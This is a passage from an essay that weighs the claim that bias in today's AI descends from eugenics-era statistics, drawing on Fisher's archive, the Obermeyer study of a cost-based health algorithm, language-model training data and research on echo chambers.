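Aylward's *A backwards book?* overturned that account with a typescript from Fisher's papers in Adelaide. The typescript is about seventy pages long and covered in Fisher's handwriting. It sets out the eugenic argument, and some passages reappear word for word in the book. It is dated August 1919, which means Fisher drafted the end of the book almost a decade before he wrote the beginning.

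According to the University of Oxford's *A Backwards Book*, Box found the typescript at the back of a cupboard and deposited it in the archive in 1968, ten years before she published her biography of Fisher, which did not mention it. For some thirty years nobody catalogued it. In 2001 Henry Bennett, the custodian of the papers, wrote to Edwards that he did not want to draw further attention to it. Edwards had relied on one of Bennett's lectures for Fisher's schooldays in 1981, and had regretted that MacKenzie could not get into the archive.

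Aylward's discovery refutes the idea that Fisher added the eugenics at the last minute. It doesn't show that the theorems in the early chapters depend on eugenics, and it has no bearing on maximum likelihood. Working on heredity also didn't commit anyone to Fisher's politics. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) report in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* that some early geneticists were keen eugenicists, while others openly opposed the movement or kept out of it.

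Machine learning courses still teach a method Fisher published in 1936 for sorting specimens into groups by combining several measurements. The paper appeared in the *Annals of Eugenics*, which seems to fit Smith's argument well. But the specimens were irises that a botanist had measured, and Fisher edited the journal, so his choice of it is hardly surprising.

UCL set up an inquiry into its eugenic past in 2018, after the revelations about the London Conference on Intelligence. When the inquiry finished in early 2020, more than half its members refused to sign its report, partly because they thought it had not looked hard enough at the conference. In June 2020 UCL removed Galton's and Pearson's names from two lecture theatres and a building. The same month, students at Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge, petitioned for the removal of a window honouring Fisher, and the college council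 agreed within three weeks. UCL formally apologised in January 2021.

The university's history does support MacKenzie's claim about institutions, and Magnello herself supplies the evidence. Galton's bequest, which she puts at £30,000 though accounts differ, paid for the chair that freed Pearson from teaching applied mathematics. He could then devote himself to what he called "the advancement of the modern theory of statistics", so money for eugenics also funded statistical work unrelated to it.

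### Checking Smith's history

Most of the factual problems in Smith's lineage don't weaken his argument. For example, Cardano's book on dice was probably published too late to influence Pascal and Fermat, but Smith could start the lineage with Pascal and Fermat instead.

Smith's date of the "late 1800s" is right for some of the ideas, since Galton coined "eugenics" in 1883, but too early for the institutions and the mathematics of intelligence. Spearman published his paper on general ability in 1904. UCL's eugenics laboratory dates from 1907 and its chair from 1911, and Fisher took the chair in 1933. These later dates do not change who influenced whom.

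Galton is unlikely to have inspired Bertillon's system of criminal measurement, because Bertillon was measuring prisoners in Paris by 1882, two years before Galton opened his own measuring laboratory in London. A more plausible source is Bertillon's father, a statistician who knew Quetelet's work. We can trace an influence from the flaw in Bertillon's system to Galton's idea of correlation, so Smith's lineage still holds if this link is reversed.

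The evidence for the Will West story is weaker. Robert Olsen, a fingerprint examiner, called it a fable in a 1987 article. Two prisoners named West did exist, but the scene in which a clerk confuses them seems to have first appeared in print about fifteen years later. Leavenworth adopted fingerprinting in 1904, after its officials saw a demonstration at the St Louis World's Fair. The two men may also have been identical twins. If so, their matching measurements are not evidence of racial bias in Bertillon's system, and Smith loses his main example of it. His technical link from correlation to face recognition does not depend on the West story.

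A more serious weakness is that Smith's lineage leaves out one of at least two sources of modern regression, and this one had nothing to do with ranking people. Stephen Stigler's *The History of Statistics* (1986) gives much of its space to astronomers and surveyors. In 1805 the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, which finds the line or curve that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. He used it to work out the orbits of comets, and most regression programs still use it. Galton's contribution was to see that a similar line could describe how two quantities vary together.

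Edwards, criticizing sociologists, describes a kind of selection bias that also applies here. Anyone who estimates the proportion of boys among schoolchildren by visiting a boys' school will overestimate it. Galton made a subtler version of this mistake. Since judges were all men and came from families averaging five children, he concluded that each had two and a half sisters and one and a half brothers, rather than about two of each. Similarly, anyone who looks for the ancestors of AI in Galton's circle will find many eugenicists.

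### Chun and Chan

Other scholars have traced similar histories since Smith's book came out. In *Discriminating Data* (2021), Wendy Chun, a media theorist who also trained as an engineer, argues that Galton and Pearson used past correlations to decide what the future should look like, and that predictive software does the same. She also covers work missing from Smith's account, by the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, who in 1954 coined "homophily" for people's tendency to befriend others like themselves. They had studied friendships in two American housing projects, one of them racially mixed, and Chun found that they left Black residents' answers out of a central part of the analysis. Software that recommends friends or films is now often designed on the assumption of homophily. If she is right, some of the segregation in online networks owes more to post-war American sociology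 than to Galton.

The usual answer to arguments like Chun's is that shops recommend products by correlation because it sells more of them, whatever Pearson wanted. Mao accepts nearly all of the history but says that regression and correlation would be just as valid if their inventors had had no interest in human breeding. Clayton is closer to Chun, and calls machine-learning models "sophisticated correlation engines". He wrote in 2024 that an AI with no understanding of causes could never solve novel logic puzzles. But models now solve research problems in mathematics, so either they have some understanding of causes or they didn't need it.

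Anita Say Chan's *Predatory Data* (2025) moves the story to the United States, where eugenicists collected data on immigrants to support laws against admitting them. Chan connects that work with present-day surveillance by technology companies, but similar purposes a century apart do not prove that one practice descended from the other. Smith's account of Lombroso faces the same objection. Chan's most useful addition is a rival tradition. In the 1890s Florence Kelley and other reformers at Hull House, a settlement in a poor district of Chicago, went door to door recording wages and nationalities, and used the results to campaign for their immigrant neighbours. Their maps reduced each household to a patch of colour on a street plan, which simplified people as drastically as Galton's grades did.

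## Whether the origins explain bias in today's AI

Even where eugenics did shape a statistical method, that history can explain bias in today's AI only if some of its influence remains. The influence could have persisted through the mathematics itself, the habits of people who use it, or the institutions that teach it and set its standards.

### The mathematics

A method's origin does not settle whether it is valid. A program that fits a line to children's heights by least squares does the same arithmetic that Legendre did for comets. Mao thinks the early statisticians invented many of their basic tools to make eugenic arguments credible, but concludes that the tools are "not contaminated by their origins".

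Mao is more worried about assumptions that go unnoticed alongside the mathematics, as in Fisher's work on family size. If the number of children per family varied only by chance, in a Poisson distribution, its variance would equal its mean, which was about 6.2. The variance was actually about 60, so something systematic was making some families larger than others. Parents' family sizes also correlated with their children's, and the correlation halved with each generation, as it would if fertility were genetic. Fisher's arithmetic was sound, but families hand down customs as well as genes, and he did not adequately separate the two. Mao thinks good mathematics makes a gap like this harder to see than it is in Galton's cruder work.

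An algorithm's arithmetic can also produce unfair results that have nothing to do with Galton or eugenics. Suppose 90 patients at a clinic each need 10 hours of care a month, and 10 patients with a rarer illness each need 20. A program that has to predict one figure for everybody and minimise the total squared error will predict the average, 11 hours. That is one hour too many for each patient in the majority and nine too few for each patient in the minority.

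Smith could reply that he objects to reducing people to quantities, not to the arithmetic, and that the reduction can do harm even when the formula is correct. This is his best answer to Mao, but the clinic case fits it poorly. The program there fails because it has too few categories. If its data also included each patient's illness, it would be right about every patient.

### Cost in place of need

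The best evidence on habits of use comes from American health care. Many hospitals there use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, predictions and outcomes for one widely used product, which outside researchers can rarely get.

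They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software, which did not use race, gave each patient a risk score and automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

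The cause was that the software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest need but used their predicted costs for the following year as a proxy. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate cost predictions were bound to understate how ill they were.

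Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed this by training new versions that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of cost and health instead, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

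The fault was in trusting a convenient proxy, much as Pearson did when he used a father's wages to represent a child's home. The mathematics was not to blame, because the bias changed while the method stayed the same. Simplification alone doesn't explain the bias either, since the better version also reduces each patient to a single score. But the developers had no need to learn to use such a proxy from Pearson, because insurers already record what every patient costs and one purpose of the programmes was to save money.

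History did affect this software, but by a route outside Smith's lineage of techniques. Obermeyer and colleagues list several reasons why less money is spent on Black patients, including poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors. Some researchers trace part of that distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. If they are right, racist science affected the algorithm through patients who avoided hospitals and so had smaller bills in the data.

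### Language models and their training data

*Algorithms in decision-making*, a 2018 UK parliamentary committee report, called unsuitable training data "perhaps the biggest source of unfair bias". The committee heard that the most widely used face recognition programs failed to detect the face of a Black researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because their developers had trained them mostly on white faces. Smith contributed comments to UCL's evidence for the inquiry. In his essay on face recognition, he blames both biased data and flawed design.

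Language models raise the same question on a much larger scale. Developers train them to avoid expressing prejudice, but a model that has learned not to state a stereotype may still act on it. For instance, if asked to assign two jobs, it might suggest clerical work for the candidate with an Arabic name and supervisory work for the one with a white-sounding name.

If a language model showed bias, the most likely cause would be its training text. In learning to predict text, a model learns which names and jobs people write about together, so a stereotype that is common in the text will shape its predictions. Later training may teach the model to reject the stereotype when someone asks about it directly, without removing the association. This explanation is much shorter than one that begins with Galton. The training text presumably includes eugenic books, but they are a small part of the data,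 and their presence is not evidence about the origins of the method.

The inheritance claim would gain support if bias remained after developers had corrected both the data and the target. Some bias would remain in the clinic example because squared error favours the majority, but the use of squared error comes from Legendre, not from eugenics.

### Ranking machines

The old mathematics of mental testing also works on language models. A researcher can collect many models' scores on standard tests and apply principal component analysis, as Hotelling did with schoolchildren's scores. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the first component will account for much of the variation in their scores.

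Thomson's warning to Spearman applies here too. A dominant axis does not prove that a model has a single general ability, and anyone who says a model does well *because* it has a high general score is treating a summary of its results as their cause. But researchers can investigate the cause more easily than Spearman could. They know roughly how much computation went into many of the models, and within a family of similar models the scores rise steadily with it. Spearman had no equivalent figure for schoolchildren. It is still tempting to mistake the summary for a cause, but the technique no longer serves its old purpose, since nobody proposes using a chatbot's test scores to decide which people should have children.

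### Teaching and institutions

Mao shares Smith's complaint about teaching, and wants students to learn where the tools came from. He claims that people who don't know the history find it easier to imagine they are immune to similar mistakes, but he doesn't expect teaching it to prevent those mistakes by itself.

A proper test of this route would compare developers who had learned the history with developers who had not, to see which group was better at spotting a bad proxy. Nobody seems to have tried this. The case of the health software suggests that professional standards matter more than lectures. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used programs and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, a standard that a developer would have had to meet even after studying Galton.

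Doctors did little to correct the error. They saw the records of patients above the 55th percentile and could enrol those they thought would benefit. The patients who joined were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if enrolment had followed the scores alone.

Later work has concentrated on catching such errors early, and neither of the following two remedies requires knowledge of eugenics. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check would have approved cost as a reliable measure, and that researchers should ask what a proxy represents before they train anything on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a test that identified the less biased target using 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data.

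### Features that people choose

Some of Smith's examples of AI are now dated. In one blog post he mocked a program that could tell satirical news from real but absurd news 90 per cent of the time. The most useful words for recognising the real stories were "Florida", "cops" and "arrested". Durham police in England had a similar but more serious tool, which used 34 facts, such as age, gender and criminal record, to predict whether a suspect would reoffend. The force later removed a postcode field because it might have counted against people from poorer areas.

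In tools like Durham's, a person chooses which facts the tool uses and can remove one. Today's language models learn their own internal representations from examples, and no one gives them a list of words to look for. They also solve open mathematical problems by finding arguments that no programmer laid out in advance. Smith's 2016 description of AI as brittle and limited to possibilities that someone can fully list does not fit these models.

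He could answer that nobody can check whether a person deserved a loan in the way they can check a proof. That difference is real, and the health study shows why greater ability would not remove it. A more capable program with the same target would predict cost even better and still underrate Black patients' illnesses. Somebody has to decide what a system should predict or what behaviour to reward in training, and that decision can introduce simplification however rich the system's own representations are. The simplification has also become harder to find, because these systems have no postcode field that someone could delete.

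### Segregated news

In his subtitle, Smith blames the internet for making people bigots, and one of his examples is that Black and white Americans see different news. He cites a finding by the American polling organisation Pew, probably from *Social Media Conversations About Race* (2016). In that report, 68 per cent of Black social media users said at least some of the posts they saw were about race, compared with 35 per cent of white users.

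The gap is large, but the survey relied on people's own estimates and did not examine algorithms. In the same survey, 28 per cent of Black users said at least some of their own posts were about race, compared with 8 per cent of white users. If people's friends are mostly of their own race, a feed that listed every friend's posts chronologically would produce a similar gap.

Dubois and Blank, in *The echo chamber is overstated*, use a January 2017 survey of 2,000 British internet users to challenge the wider fear that people online meet only opinions they already hold. Each respondent got a score from 0 to 48 for how often they used twelve sources of political information, from television to social media. Respondents also reported how often they came across views they disagreed with, checked a different source, or changed their minds. People with more varied sources were less likely to be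 in an echo chamber on all five of the study's measures. Only 148 respondents, about 8 per cent, both scored ten or less and had no interest in politics.

The questions themselves produce part of this result. Variety of sources was the strongest predictor of how often people checked a source other than their usual one (standardised coefficient 0.50), but people who use many sources do that almost by definition. The coefficient was lowest, at 0.31, for meeting opinions they disagreed with, which is closest to what most people mean by escaping an echo chamber. Dubois and Blank were also studying people's choices, and say that algorithmic filtering was not their main concern. Google funded the data collection but did not see the paper before publication. In the University of Oxford's *Social media and internet not cause of political polarisation* (2018), Blank said that the cause of polarisation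 "is not social media or the internet", which goes well beyond this evidence.

*Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) simulates people whose opinions move closer together when they meet, as long as those opinions are not too far apart. When the platform favours meetings between people who nearly agree, the population splits into more camps. This supports Smith if real platforms work the same way and real people respond as the simulated ones do.

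A better test is an experiment on real users, in which a platform switches a random group to chronological feeds and researchers check whether that group becomes less polarised than everyone else. Even then, a short trial might not undo the effect of years of personalised feeds.

### Diversity instead of one best answer

Smith's remedy is to promote diversity and stop optimising everything towards a single best answer. When Facebook introduced new terms, he urged users to refuse its personalisation options, citing a student's unpublished results. Those results probably appeared later in Sikder, Smith and colleagues' *A minimalistic model of bias, polarization and misinformation in social networks* (2020), which presents a later version of the model in which a stubborn minority polarises a network. In this version, a news feed that filters out unwelcome information counts as a kind of stubbornness.

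The open-minded people in the model end up with different mixtures of evidence about some true statement. The variance between them is approximately

$$\sigma^2\approx\frac{f q^2}{k}\,x(1-x),$$

where $f$ is the fraction of people who are stubborn, $q$ is the chance that they reject an unwelcome piece of evidence, $k$ is the number of contacts each person has, and $x$ is the average share of evidence in favour of the truth. Suppose that share is 60 per cent, and a fifth of people reject everything unwelcome. With ten contacts each, about 7 per cent of the open-minded people come to believe the statement is false. With twenty contacts, only about 2 per cent do.

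More contact with other people therefore helps, as Smith hoped. But in the model, some stubbornness also makes the population more accurate. If almost everyone is open-minded, a handful of stubborn people can determine what the rest believe. Larger stubborn camps on both sides keep both kinds of evidence in circulation. Sikder and colleagues compared the model's predictions with American survey data on global warming and found some agreement, but they describe this as an initial exploration.

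Smith's other evidence comes from genetic algorithms. *Algorithms and the evolution of graphics (and society)* relies on the work of David Goldberg, Smith's PhD supervisor, who calculated how to balance selection, which copies good solutions, with mixing, which combines pieces of different ones. Goldberg then checked his calculations by running thousands of genetic algorithms. In a population of 1,000, copies of the current best solution take over in about ten generations if they double every generation, or in three if they multiply tenfold. Mixing has to find something better before then, because swapping pieces between identical copies produces nothing new.

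Smith compares selection to the pressure that algorithms put on our choices, and mixing to people exchanging ideas. He argues that society needs a similar balance, partly because many human problems have no optimal answer. But Goldberg ran his algorithms on mathematical optimisation problems, where he could tell whether one had succeeded. If a human problem has no best answer, we cannot use his results to work out how much diversity it needs. Genetic algorithms also have a mixed record in engineering. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, found that they had played only a modest role as a design tool. Smith's early work on artificial immune systems is a better comparison, because no single solution could succeed there.

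The health study offers more direct support for his remedy, although it had nothing to do with evolution. Obermeyer and colleagues trained several programs with different targets, and all of them predicted reasonably well. The patients ranked highest by the cost program accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending, and those ranked highest by the chronic-illness program accounted for 12.1 per cent. A developer who kept only the best predictor of cost would have discarded the chronic-illness program, which put nearly twice as many Black patients in the highest-risk group.
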